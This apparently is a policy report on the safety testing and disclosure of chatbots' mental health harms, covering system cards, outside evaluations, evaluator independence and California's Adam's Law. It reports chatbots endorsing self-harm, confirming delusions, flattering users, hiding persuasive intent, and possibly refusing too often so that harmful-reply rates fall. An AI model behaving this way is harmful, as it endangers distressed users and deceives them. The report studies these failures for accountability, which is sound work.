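Readers can't use the cards to track progress from year to year. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, because it keeps changing its policies, judges and test sets. The new card's scores for older models may also come from later versions of those models than the ones people first used. To show a trend, OpenAI would have to keep one set of conversations fixed and run every new model on it, alongside the newer, harder tests.

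On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test, and it recorded the change in the card. HealthBench is public, so outsiders could have found the error by running the test themselves, but they can't check a private test of emotional reliance this way.

Mental health gets little prominence at launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important things to know about Astra's safety, and none mentions mental health, suicide or emotional reliance. The closest point covers "higher-risk scenarios" and limits for users under 18.

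Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 9 June, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 lacks some safeguards and is open only to vetted partners. The card has the most detailed results of the three, with margins of error and a description of what went wrong.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
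|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions the text describes | Delusions, psychosis, mania, emotional reliance, self-harm | Suicide, self-harm, disordered eating | Self-harm for all ages; emotional reliance and eating disorders for under-18s |
| Multi-turn tests | Not stated | Scored for suicide and self-harm; staff review for disordered eating | Yes, for self-harm |
| Safeguards during tests | Not stated | Results with and without the app's system prompt | Mostly off, on for some tests |
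| Unnecessary refusals | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Explanation of failures | None | Staff describe the main kinds | General description of improvements |

Companies choose different test conditions and write their own rubrics, so readers can't use their scores to tell whose model is safest. Transluce's evaluation is more useful for that comparison because it applied the same test to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok).

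### The lower scores for Claude Fable 5

For Anthropic's multi-turn tests, its policy experts write a persona with aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user and tries to steer the conversation towards harm. The tested model passes only if it responds appropriately throughout. The scores for suicide and self-harm were:

| Model | Through the API, without a system prompt | In Anthropic's app, claude.ai |
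|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | Not available there |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |

Fable 5 gave harmless replies to single messages about the same subjects 99.34% of the time through the API. A company that ran only single-turn tests would have reported nearly perfect results.

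Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and found that the new model was better at acknowledging hopelessness without agreeing that nothing would ever change. But it more often suggested substitute actions for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute and that research has not shown to reduce the urge. It was also more likely to give users a diagnosis they hadn't mentioned, such as depression. Like Mythos Preview, it sometimes endorsed self-harm as a way of coping, or agreed with users who wanted to avoid professional help.

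Before the release, Anthropic changed the system prompt in claude.ai to address all four behaviours. The change made the substitute actions and diagnoses less frequent and partly reduced agreement with avoiding help. It had less effect on the endorsement of self-harm as a way of coping, which Anthropic may address through training in a later model. In the card's summary, Anthropic calls these issues "largely dealt with" by the new prompt. That is fair for the overall score in claude.ai but too generous for the endorsement of self-harm, and it doesn't apply to other companies' apps built on the model.

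The margins imply that each score comes from a fairly small number of conversations. If they are ordinary 95% margins, Fable 5's score through the API comes from about 50 conversations. The 12-point gap with Mythos Preview could then be due to chance, although the experts' reading supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model had become worse. The improvement from 58% to 96% is far too large to be due to chance, but about 50 conversations are too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent in claude.ai.

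The 96% also depends on a prompt that Anthropic can change at any time. Anthropic used a near-final version for the test and calls the result a snapshot from early June. A company that builds its own app on Fable 5 starts closer to 58%, unless it writes similar instructions. Anthropic encourages such companies to add safeguards, but the card has no information on how many do.

Helplines for disordered eating show how the app and the model can differ. Fable 5's training data apparently included a helpline that has since closed. The claude.ai prompt directs users to a working one, but the model may still recommend the closed one when it runs in another company's app.

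The case shows that testing can improve a product even without a release threshold. Anthropic found a problem, reduced it before launch and published figures that made its model look bad. It did not publish a score at which it would have delayed the release. In the same card, Anthropic names capability levels for chemical and biological weapons and explains which one it thinks the model has reached. Critics can use those levels to dispute its judgement, but they have no similar standard for suicide and self-harm and can only object that 58% seems low.

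A threshold would have needed careful wording to affect which models were released. A rule against releasing a model that is clearly worse than the last one would probably have allowed Fable 5's release, because the test was too small to show a clear decline. A rule requiring 80% would have blocked all four models in the table if applied to the API results, but none if applied to the claude.ai results. Thresholds can also make companies less candid, because a company that must act on a bad score has a reason to write an easier test. Outsiders therefore need to see the test as well as the score.

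### Seven forms of disclosure

Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. An auditor examines a company's records as well as its published totals. For mental health tests, the equivalent records would be the rubrics, conversations and decisions behind a score, and disclosing each would let outsiders check a different claim.

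| Form | Usual audience | What it lets someone check | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Public | Whether the company reports a better or worse result than before | The test and the scoring |
| Method and rubric | Public and researchers | Whether clinicians agree with the standard, and whether the conversations are long and hard enough | That staff followed the method |
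| Transcripts | Researchers, or everyone if the users are simulated | Whether the judge scored the replies correctly | That the company released every run |
| Results with and without safeguards | Public and app developers | How much of the safety comes from the model and how much from the product | That the safeguards stay in place |
| Usage data | Researchers | Whether simulated users resemble real ones, and how many people a failure might affect | The detector that produced the data |
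| Incident reports | Regulators, sometimes the public | Whether failures among users match what the tests predicted | That the company found and reported the incidents |
| Confidential audit | An auditor or regulator | Whether public claims match internal records | The auditor's competence and independence |

To check the claim that OpenAI's October 2025 update made ChatGPT safer for people with delusions, outsiders need more than the headline score, which shows a large improvement on OpenAI's own test. A psychiatrist could use the rubric to judge whether the replies OpenAI forbids are the dangerous ones, and the transcripts to look for replies that passed but still confirmed a delusion. Usage data would show whether the test conversations resemble those of real users, and incident reports could reveal a kind of failure that nobody had tested for. None of these would show whether users' health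 improved.

A few simple additions would make the current cards much more informative. A company could publish a single table with the number of conversations, their average length, the margin of error and how often the judge agrees with clinicians, all without revealing any test questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also recommends stating what a test is for and what kind of use it represents. In a mental health test, this would show readers whether the simulated user is a typical person in distress or someone pushing hard for a bad reply, which matters because a 5% failure rate would be much more alarming with typical users.

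Disclosures are easier to use when a company reports the same items each time. If it reports results on emotional reliance one year and omits them the next, readers have to guess whether the result was bad or the test had become outdated. The company could avoid this by keeping a public list of its mental health tests and explaining why it retires any of them.

### Transluce's evaluation as an example of checkable work

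Transluce published most of the material behind its evaluation of 77 model variants. Its SimMH-Chat dataset contains the simulated conversations, over a million judging results, the personas and the rubrics. A second dataset, MHUsage, contains the anonymised patterns of real use from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Someone who doubts one of Transluce's figures can therefore read the conversations behind it. Clinicians can rescore a sample and compare their verdicts with the automated judge's. A researcher who thinks Transluce is too strict about fiction on suicide can exclude that behaviour and see whether the ranking of models changes. Another team can run the same personas on a model released later. Transluce's chief scientist told Axios that it planned to make this easier by releasing its evaluation tools by the end of 2026.

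Outsiders still have to take some of the work on trust, because they can't check the patterns in MHUsage against the original chats. Developers could also train future models on the published personas.

Transluce also published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company could use the terms of such an agreement to delay publication, demand changes or withhold the model version that most people use. Readers can check the template for these powers instead of relying on a general assurance of independence.

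OpenAI has published some of its terms for outside testers. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024), for safety researchers who wanted to try forthcoming models, allowed the company to stop providing access and to review the researchers' prompts and the model's replies to enforce the terms. These may be reasonable precautions for an unreleased model, but reviewing prompts also lets the company see what a tester is looking for. In a later post on external testing, OpenAI described its confidentiality and publication terms.

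### AEF-1 and the dispute over independence

Transluce's report includes a disclosure under AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations of AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, issued the standard in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so it reports against a standard it helped create.

AEF-1 covers an evaluator's independence, its access and the transparency of its results. The company whose system is being tested must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts of interest, and the checklist covers whether anyone on the team also works for the company or a direct competitor.

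*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these conditions leave large gaps. The employment question covers only current jobs, so it misses someone who left the company last month or is negotiating for a job there. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. The ban on control applies to the company under test but not expressly to its competitors. The paper also points out that an evaluator may soften its findings because it hopes to be invited back, which no checklist can rule out.

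One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Transluce's mental health report. One of its co-authors had earlier consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists that person as a contributor to the system card for GPT-4o, a model the report evaluates. GPT-4o did badly in the report, so the example is weak evidence that the connection biased the results in OpenAI's favor. It is better evidence of a gap in the checklist, because evaluators should disclose such connections themselves instead of leaving critics to point them out. The published transcripts reduce the problem, since anyone who suspects bias can rescore the conversations.

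Goodfire is another example. In November 2026, OpenAI chose it as one of the organisations that would examine its models from inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

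The forum has since asked for more when evaluators work inside AI companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. It says AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. The letter also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. That would suit mental health tests, where experienced psychiatrists can disagree about the same reply.

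Companies can still choose which outsiders get access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on tests run by companies or by assessors they have selected, and proposes a clearinghouse for accreditation and funding. "Entirely" is too strong for mental health, because university researchers have tested many models through the public API without a company's invitation. But the objection holds for unreleased models, internal records and anonymised usage data, which outsiders can get only if the company agrees.

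### Reasons for withholding information

Companies have four main reasons to withhold parts of their mental health tests, and each justifies withholding less than a company might want to.

**User privacy.** OpenAI draws its hardest test conversations from real use, and people may have told ChatGPT things they have told nobody else. Removing names isn't always enough, because a rare illness or an unusual family history can identify someone. Privacy is a good reason not to publish real chats without consent, but it doesn't justify withholding rubrics, error rates or conversations with simulated users. MHUsage shows that companies can share patterns of use without the chats, and the Stanford researchers got full conversations from people who agreed to provide them. A company could also let outside clinicians read a sample under a duty of confidentiality.

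A developer could train a model to do well on a published test, for example by using VERA-MH's public personas. Publishing only part of a test reduces this risk, and Scale AI has released only half of DistressBench. OpenAI does something similar for jailbreaks. Half the attacks in each static test of Astra came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to create training data. Either approach would work for the personas in a mental health test.

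Evaluators can also keep a test secret from the company whose model they are testing. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how to do this with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner can't read. The company and the evaluator first agree on open-source code for the enclave to run. The company then supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the prompts, and neither can inspect what the other supplied. The enclave also guarantees that nobody has swapped the agreed code. Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in a trial of the method with a private set of prompts about harmful content. In a test for mental health harms, the evaluator could publish the rubric and a few sample conversations and keep the rest private.

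One reason to withhold test transcripts is that they could contain information about suicide that might endanger a reader. Evaluators can remove those passages or give the full version only to approved researchers. They can also design the test to avoid the problem, as SIM-VAIL did by telling its simulated users never to ask for a suicide method. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises the Canadian institute's approach as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold details such as weapons datasets and jailbreak techniques. Most conversations about delusions or emotional reliance contain nothing comparable, so this reason applies to only a small part of a mental health test.

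A low score may help someone who sues the company. A lawyer could cite the August 2025 model's score of 0.273 to argue that OpenAI's product was unsafe, even though OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer to publish less or test less. But withholding results offers limited protection, because people who sue in the United States can usually demand relevant internal documents. A company that never tested for an obvious risk may also have trouble defending itself.

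Legal exposure is the hardest of the four reasons to answer, because publishing a bad result can cost a company money, and a company that doesn't test has no bad result to publish. One answer is to require every large developer to run the tests, so that a cautious company gains nothing by avoiding them. Another is to show the most sensitive records to an auditor or regulator in confidence, as Adam's Law would do. The public would learn less, but the company would find it harder to hide a bad result from everyone.

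## Whether disclosure by itself protects users

Publishing a test result does not change how a chatbot behaves. The argument that disclosure protects users depends on a chain of four steps:

1. A developer publishes information about a risk.
2. Someone reads and understands it.
3. That person is able to act on it.
4. Their action changes the product or reduces users' exposure to it.

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar sequence, the "action cycle", for US laws that make organisations publish facts about their products. When the cycle works, people change what they buy or demand, and the organisation notices and improves. The paper counts a law as effective only if its effects significantly advance the law's purpose. If a worried user reads a poor score and moves to another chatbot, the disclosure has had an effect, but it has protected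 the user only if the new chatbot treats them better.

### Who can complete the chain

Published test results can protect users by leading them to avoid a risky chatbot, or by helping someone else get the developer to fix it. Suppose 10,000 people with delusions use a chatbot, and its developer publishes how often the chatbot confirms delusions. If 1% of them see the figure, half of those understand it, and half of those switch to a safer chatbot, 25 people benefit. Now suppose a journalist reports the figure, and the bad publicity has a 10% chance of making the developer correct the fault. A correction would reach all 10,000 people, so the expected number who benefit is 1,000. These numbers are invented, but a correction will usually help far more people than individual choices do.

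| Reader | Can they understand it? | What can they do? | What usually limits the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in crisis | Perhaps, but they are unlikely to look | Close the app or switch | Illness, attachment and bad timing |
| Parent | Yes, if it is short and clear | Limit a child's use | It protects one child at a time |
| Researcher | Yes, with the rubric and transcripts | Repeat the test and publish | No power over the developer |
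| Journalist | Yes, with expert help | Tell a large audience | The developer can ignore the story |
| Regulator | Yes, with enough staff | Whatever the law allows | Few laws cover these harms |
| Court | Yes, with expert witnesses | Award damages or order changes | Someone has usually been hurt already |

People in crisis have the most at stake, but they are the least likely to read a disclosure and act on it. Fung and colleagues argue that disclosure generally works only when the information becomes "embedded" in people's routines, so that it reaches them when and where they make a choice, in a form they can use. A system card appears on the developer's website on launch day, but a distressed person may open the app months later and isn't comparing models when they do.

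The closest precedent that Fung and colleagues describe is the disclosure of medical errors by hospitals. In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine reported that these errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Several states made hospitals disclose errors so that patients could choose safer hospitals. This had not worked by 2004, for reasons that also apply to chatbots. Investigators found it hard to tell an error from an unavoidable bad outcome. Patients often arrived in an emergency with little choice of hospital, and otherwise relied on their doctors, relatives and friends to choose one. Officials could not easily check whether hospitals had reported every error because few people witnessed them, and a harmful conversation with a chatbot usually has no witness except the user.

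Parents are in a better position to act on disclosures, since they can decide whether a child may use an app before anything goes wrong. But they would need a summary they could read in a minute, and current system cards don't provide one.

Researchers and journalists can help by explaining technical results, as the newsletter Platformer did when it converted OpenAI's percentages of distressed users into numbers of people, but they can't make a developer change anything. A regulator sometimes can, but it may not need published information to start an inquiry. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, ordered companies to explain their testing. Courts can also demand internal documents, and a user's own chat history is often better evidence of a particular injury than a system card.

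### Restaurant grades as the model of success

Supporters of disclosure have long used restaurant hygiene grades as their best example. Since January 1998, restaurants in most of Los Angeles County have displayed an A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. The grade is simple and independent of the restaurant, and customers see it as they decide where to eat.

In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that restaurant inspection scores had risen, customers had become more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after that study. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the drop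 in admissions in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues found that the health result did not hold up. The original study covered 1995 to 1999, and they extended the hospital data to 1983 to 2009. The longer record showed a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California that had begun to fade before Los Angeles introduced grades. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect". Los Angeles showed no greater fall than those counties did.

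Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply. They agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly larger than in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. The outbreak therefore seems the better explanation, although these tests don't rule out spillovers.

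Evidence from New York City is more favourable. University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Letter Grade Program Linked to Declines in Salmonella Infections* reports that after the city began grading restaurants, its salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, compared with the period before grading. National rates had not changed in 20 years, according to *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (2018), so a general decline is unlikely to explain the fall. The lead researcher describes the result as an association, not proof that grades caused the fall.

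The evidence that customers respond to a clear warning is stronger. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions there by a further 9%, and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. The scores were already public, so these effects came from how and where customers saw them.

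Grades also depend on the people who award them. *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil founded, acknowledges that this research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

A letter grade for chatbots would face greater difficulties than one for restaurants. Mental health tests rank models differently, and experienced psychiatrists can disagree about the same reply. Developers also produce most of the published scores, whereas outside inspectors grade restaurants. Switching chatbots can be harder than choosing another restaurant, because someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may feel that they are losing a friend. Even if grades led developers to improve their scores, the number of people falling ill might not drop, as the dispute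 over Los Angeles illustrates.

### The dispute over mandatory disclosure

Ben-Shahar and his co-author Carl Schneider reject disclosure as a way to regulate almost anything. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) calls it perhaps "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law". He describes two problems: "overload", where a single disclosure contains more than people can absorb, and "accumulation", where people receive too many disclosures to read, even if each one were excellent.

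His example of accumulation is the mortgage. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a simpler loan form, which did well in laboratory tests. But borrowers receive it as one of at least 50 forms, often totaling more than 100 pages, when they complete a purchase. A chatbot user likewise faces terms of service, a privacy policy, warnings about mistakes and perhaps a crisis banner. Adding a mental health score would probably do little, however well it was presented.

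Two reviewers in The Regulatory Review criticize the book for different reasons. One argues that it overreaches by ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work. The other accepts that disclosure mostly fails but objects to blaming disclosure itself, arguing that the underlying problem is that governments let companies use it as a "fig leaf" in place of rules that protect consumers.

Supporters of disclosure are less optimistic than this dispute suggests. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009) examines 18 disclosure policies and concludes that such policies are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) says governments should look for another approach when no agreed measures exist, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. All three conditions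 currently apply to testing AI models for mental health harms in the United States. Weil and colleagues suggest a ban where differing responses to information would leave people exposed to an unacceptable hazard, such as mercury in food.

Partial disclosure can also make things worse. Weil and colleagues describe how hospitals that must publish some safety results may neglect areas of safety they don't have to report on, or become reluctant to admit high-risk patients. Similarly, a chatbot developer that had to publish only its rate of harmful replies could lower that rate by making its model refuse more often. This is another reason to publish the rate of unnecessary refusals too.

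Ben-Shahar's objections are stronger for ordinary users than for experts. He argues that intermediaries, who digest complex information and advise others, don't need mandatory disclosure to do their work. That is true for released AI models, which researchers can test themselves, but they do need it to assess unreleased models or to learn how many users show signs of crisis.

### Notices that the user is talking to an AI

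Some laws require a different kind of transparency, a notice that the user is talking to a machine. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this since 2 August 2026. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), New York requires AI companions to give a notice at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours if it continues. California requires a notice when a person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, and repeated notices for minors. A user who reads these notices still doesn't know how well the system behaves in a crisis.

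Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a notice in the week before the EU rule took effect. They asked 1,500 British adults to talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Everyone used the same chatbot, but the researchers randomly assigned people to see no notice, a prominent AI label, or the label plus the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

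| What people saw | Average change in attitude, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Labeling the chatbot as an AI made no meaningful difference, apparently because people already knew it was one. Between 98% and 99% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one. Learning what the chatbot was trying to do, however, cut its influence by about half.

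The experiment used short political conversations, so it does not show how a lonely person would respond to an AI companion. But it suggests that a notice could be more useful if, for example, it told users that the developer designed the character to seek affection or keep them talking. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such notices, and that a company could describe its purpose misleadingly. They argue that the disclosure should be binding and open to audit.

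Telling people that they are talking to an AI can make them feel less close to it when they would otherwise think it was human. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 492 German students exchanged increasingly personal answers with a partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came from a language model or from people who had written them earlier. Students who thought their partner was an AI wrote less and felt less close to it, but still developed some closeness. The study excluded people with mental health problems, and users of companion apps normally know from the start that the companion is artificial.

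An AI label can also reduce the comfort people get from a conversation. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which people rated AI-written replies as more empathetic when a label attributed them to a human. But in a study summarised in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by humans and AI when both had accurate labels. Losing some comfort might discourage a lonely user from relying emotionally on the AI, or it might just make them feel worse.

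Knowing that a chatbot is artificial does not prevent attachment. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied accounts of teenagers' overreliance on AI companions and found that knowing this had not prevented guilt, obligation, grief or distress. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a study in which students who attended week-long programming workshops came to see Amazon's Alexa as more intelligent and felt closer to it.

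Telling users that a chatbot is an AI does not contradict the delusions that researchers have found most often in chat logs. Someone who believes that a chatbot has become conscious already agrees that it is an AI. A notice that the chatbot has no feelings would address the belief more directly, but the user might trust the chatbot's own claims instead.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argue that repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could do harm. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says that telling an isolated person that their only source of support isn't human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". They also warn that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. Their argument is based on research on attachment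 and loneliness rather than a trial of reminders. They support more research on when reminders help and when an app should pause them.

Timing might matter more than frequency. A reminder every three hours would probably miss most users, since OpenAI's figures show that very few teenagers chat for that long without a break. It would reach the heaviest users, who may be most at risk of emotional reliance and also most upset by the reminder. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes that chatbots instead tell users when a conversation has shifted from help with a task to emotional support. Someone who opened the app to write a job application might not have noticed the change. A trial could randomly assign lonely volunteers to this notice, a standard reminder or neither, then compare the groups' distress and the time they spend with other people over several months.

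### Why transparency may still be worth requiring

Fung, Graham and Weil are the main academic supporters of regulation by disclosure, provided that its designers follow the action cycle. In AI, Brundage argues for outside audits, and Transluce has published its conversations and rubrics so that others can check them. Their case does not depend on distressed users reading system cards.

Disclosure lets researchers test whether a developer's claims are true, lawmakers see which risks companies already know how to measure, and courts compare what a company said in public with what its staff knew. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as reasons to block a launch. Outsiders can ask whether it has kept that promise only because the company published it.

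App developers can use disclosures directly. A company planning to build a companion app on Claude Fable 5 can learn from Anthropic's card that it needs to write and test its own safety instructions. It understands the product and gets this information while it can still change what its users receive.

Disclosure rules may also lead companies to improve before anyone outside responds. Weil and colleagues cite research on US chemical companies that reduced toxic pollution when the law required them to disclose it, before the press and public had reacted. Managers may not have known the totals until they had to collect them, or may have wanted to avoid embarrassment. A developer that must publish an emotional reliance score might likewise fix a problem before launch. But Fung and colleagues note that some chemical companies may have switched to chemicals they did not have to report, which were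 possibly more toxic.

Disclosure costs little for a developer that already runs the tests. Writing up the method and preparing simulated conversations for release takes staff time, but far less than training a model. The larger risk is that a published result could help someone sue the company, though this risk is also one way disclosure puts pressure on companies.

Mental health testing is still unsettled, which strengthens the case for disclosure to experts but weakens the case for disclosure to consumers. A government that set a pass mark today might lock in a rubric that clinicians later reject. Publishing rubrics, transcripts and error rates lets researchers debate the standard and improve it. A simple grade for consumers would hide that disagreement. Weil and colleagues advise against relying on standardised disclosure in this situation.

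### Adler's demand for proof

Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for four years and has since studied the psychological risks of chatbots independently. On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had "mitigated" the mental health issues affecting ChatGPT users and would allow erotic content for verified adults. In a New York Times essay that also appeared as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Adler objected that Altman had given little evidence that the issues had been mitigated. Adler believes that OpenAI wants its products to be safe, but he argued that it has a record of ignoring well-known risks and should prove its claim before bringing erotica back.

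When OpenAI made the announcement, it had not settled how erotica might affect users' wellbeing. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, an excerpt from a New York Times investigation, reports that the company planned to ask a new council of outside experts about this.

On 27 October, OpenAI published much better scores for delusions and emotional reliance. The scores supported part of Altman's claim, but they came from OpenAI's own test and judge, and they did not show how erotic conversations would affect people already emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Better evidence might include tests of the adult product with simulated lonely users, a check of the results by outside clinicians, and a limited release in which volunteers reported on their relationships and daily lives over several months.

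Adler demands that a company prove its product is safe before launching it, whereas ordinary disclosure lets the company launch first and leave critics to find out whether it is safe. Requiring proof means that someone other than the company has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and a publication requirement doesn't provide for that.

Disclosure does the least to protect people who are already using a faulty model. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot confirms delusions, such as a man's belief that his neighbours are signalling to him with their porch light, in 20% of conversations with delusional users. If the developer publishes the figure but changes nothing, the chatbot will still confirm delusions in about 200 of the next 1,000 such conversations.

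Information can also arrive too late for users to act on. OpenAI's poor score for its August 2025 model appeared 24 days after the company had replaced that model in ChatGPT. To protect current users, a developer has to correct the model, restrict a risky feature or contact the people affected, not just publish a score.

### Whether disclosure made newer models safer

In several independent tests, newer models reinforce delusions and assist with suicide much less often than older ones. Public reaction to published scores is an unlikely explanation, although developers began publishing mental health scores during the same period. OpenAI published scores on its new mental health tests only after it had released both GPT-5 and the October 2025 update, so reaction to those scores could not have caused either improvement.

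Expecting to publish might still have encouraged OpenAI to do the work, as it apparently encouraged the chemical companies. Earlier disclosures, such as OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, could also have had some effect. However, users noticed that model's flattery within two days of its release, and OpenAI withdrew it before publishing the detailed account.

Several other pressures coincided with the improvement. The Raine lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission's orders and California's companion chatbot law came between August and October 2025, while journalists were reporting on users who had lost touch with reality. Developers also had better training methods and more experience of these failures. California's Adam's Law is a less likely cause. It was signed on 10 September 2026, and its duty to assess risks to children before a release starts on 1 July 2027 (Brinsa, 2026,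 *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*). The newest models in Transluce's evaluation came out in July 2026, so the law could have influenced them only if developers anticipated it.

The New York Times investigation reports that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Publishing a safety score counters that pressure only if customers care about the score.

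Separating the effect of disclosure would require the kind of comparison that exposed the problem with the Los Angeles study:

effect of disclosure = change at companies that published − change at companies that did not

Suppose the rate of confirming delusions fell from 75% to 15% at companies that published scores, and from 75% to 25% at companies that didn't. The publishers improved by 60 percentage points, but the estimated effect of disclosure would be only 10 points, because the other companies improved by 50 without it. Companies that choose to publish may already care more about safety, which would make this estimate too high. If the other companies copied the publishers' methods, the estimate would be too low, much as Jin and Leslie suggest happened in the counties around Los Angeles.

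Researchers could get a clearer answer from a law that required some developers to publish their results from a fixed date, because those developers would not have chosen whether to take part. They could also compare different behaviours in one developer's models. If the developer had to publish its delusion score but not its emotional reliance score, and only its models' handling of delusions improved faster than before, disclosure would be a plausible cause. Outside evaluators would need to measure both behaviours with the same test before and after the law took effect, because the developer could otherwise improve its score by making its own test easier.

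## Legal duties and remedies beyond disclosure

A law can make a developer correct a fault, pay for damage or withdraw a product, which publishing a test result does not do by itself. California's SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, is one of the most detailed attempts to apply such duties to chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Its main duties start on 1 July 2027, and nearly all of them protect only users under 18.

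### The risk assessment before a release

Summaries of Adam's Law often describe earlier drafts. For example, GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) prints the final text below a summary that mentions annual risk assessments and a yearly public report by the state attorney general, neither of which is in the final text.

The law applies to "operators", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can count as companion chatbots, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June draft.

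Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot that children may use, an operator has to document a risk assessment. The assessment summarises the results of the operator's evaluations for four kinds of harm:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- unlawful discrimination

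The operator also outlines its methods, cites the public benchmarks it consulted and describes any outside experts who helped. If it used only public benchmarks, it has to explain why. It must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it identified.

A substantial modification is any update that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably have qualified, but an operator has to decide this before release, and OpenAI had seen little sign of the problem in its measurements. The operator also has to do the assessment before the chatbot reaches "users in the state", which on a plain reading includes Californians in an A/B test.

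The law sets no pass mark for testing. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in 2% of test conversations with simulated teenagers, and retraining lowers the rate to 1%, the operator has found and reduced a risk, but the law does not specify whether 1% is low enough. A prosecutor or court might decide that later, after children had used the product. Legislators could have required each operator to set its own release thresholds in advance and follow them, without writing a fixed score into the statute.

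### What children's chatbots must and must not do

Four settings apply to children by default, and only a parent who has linked an account can change them. The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation to another, sends no push notifications, and stops after an hour of continuous use or two hours in a day.

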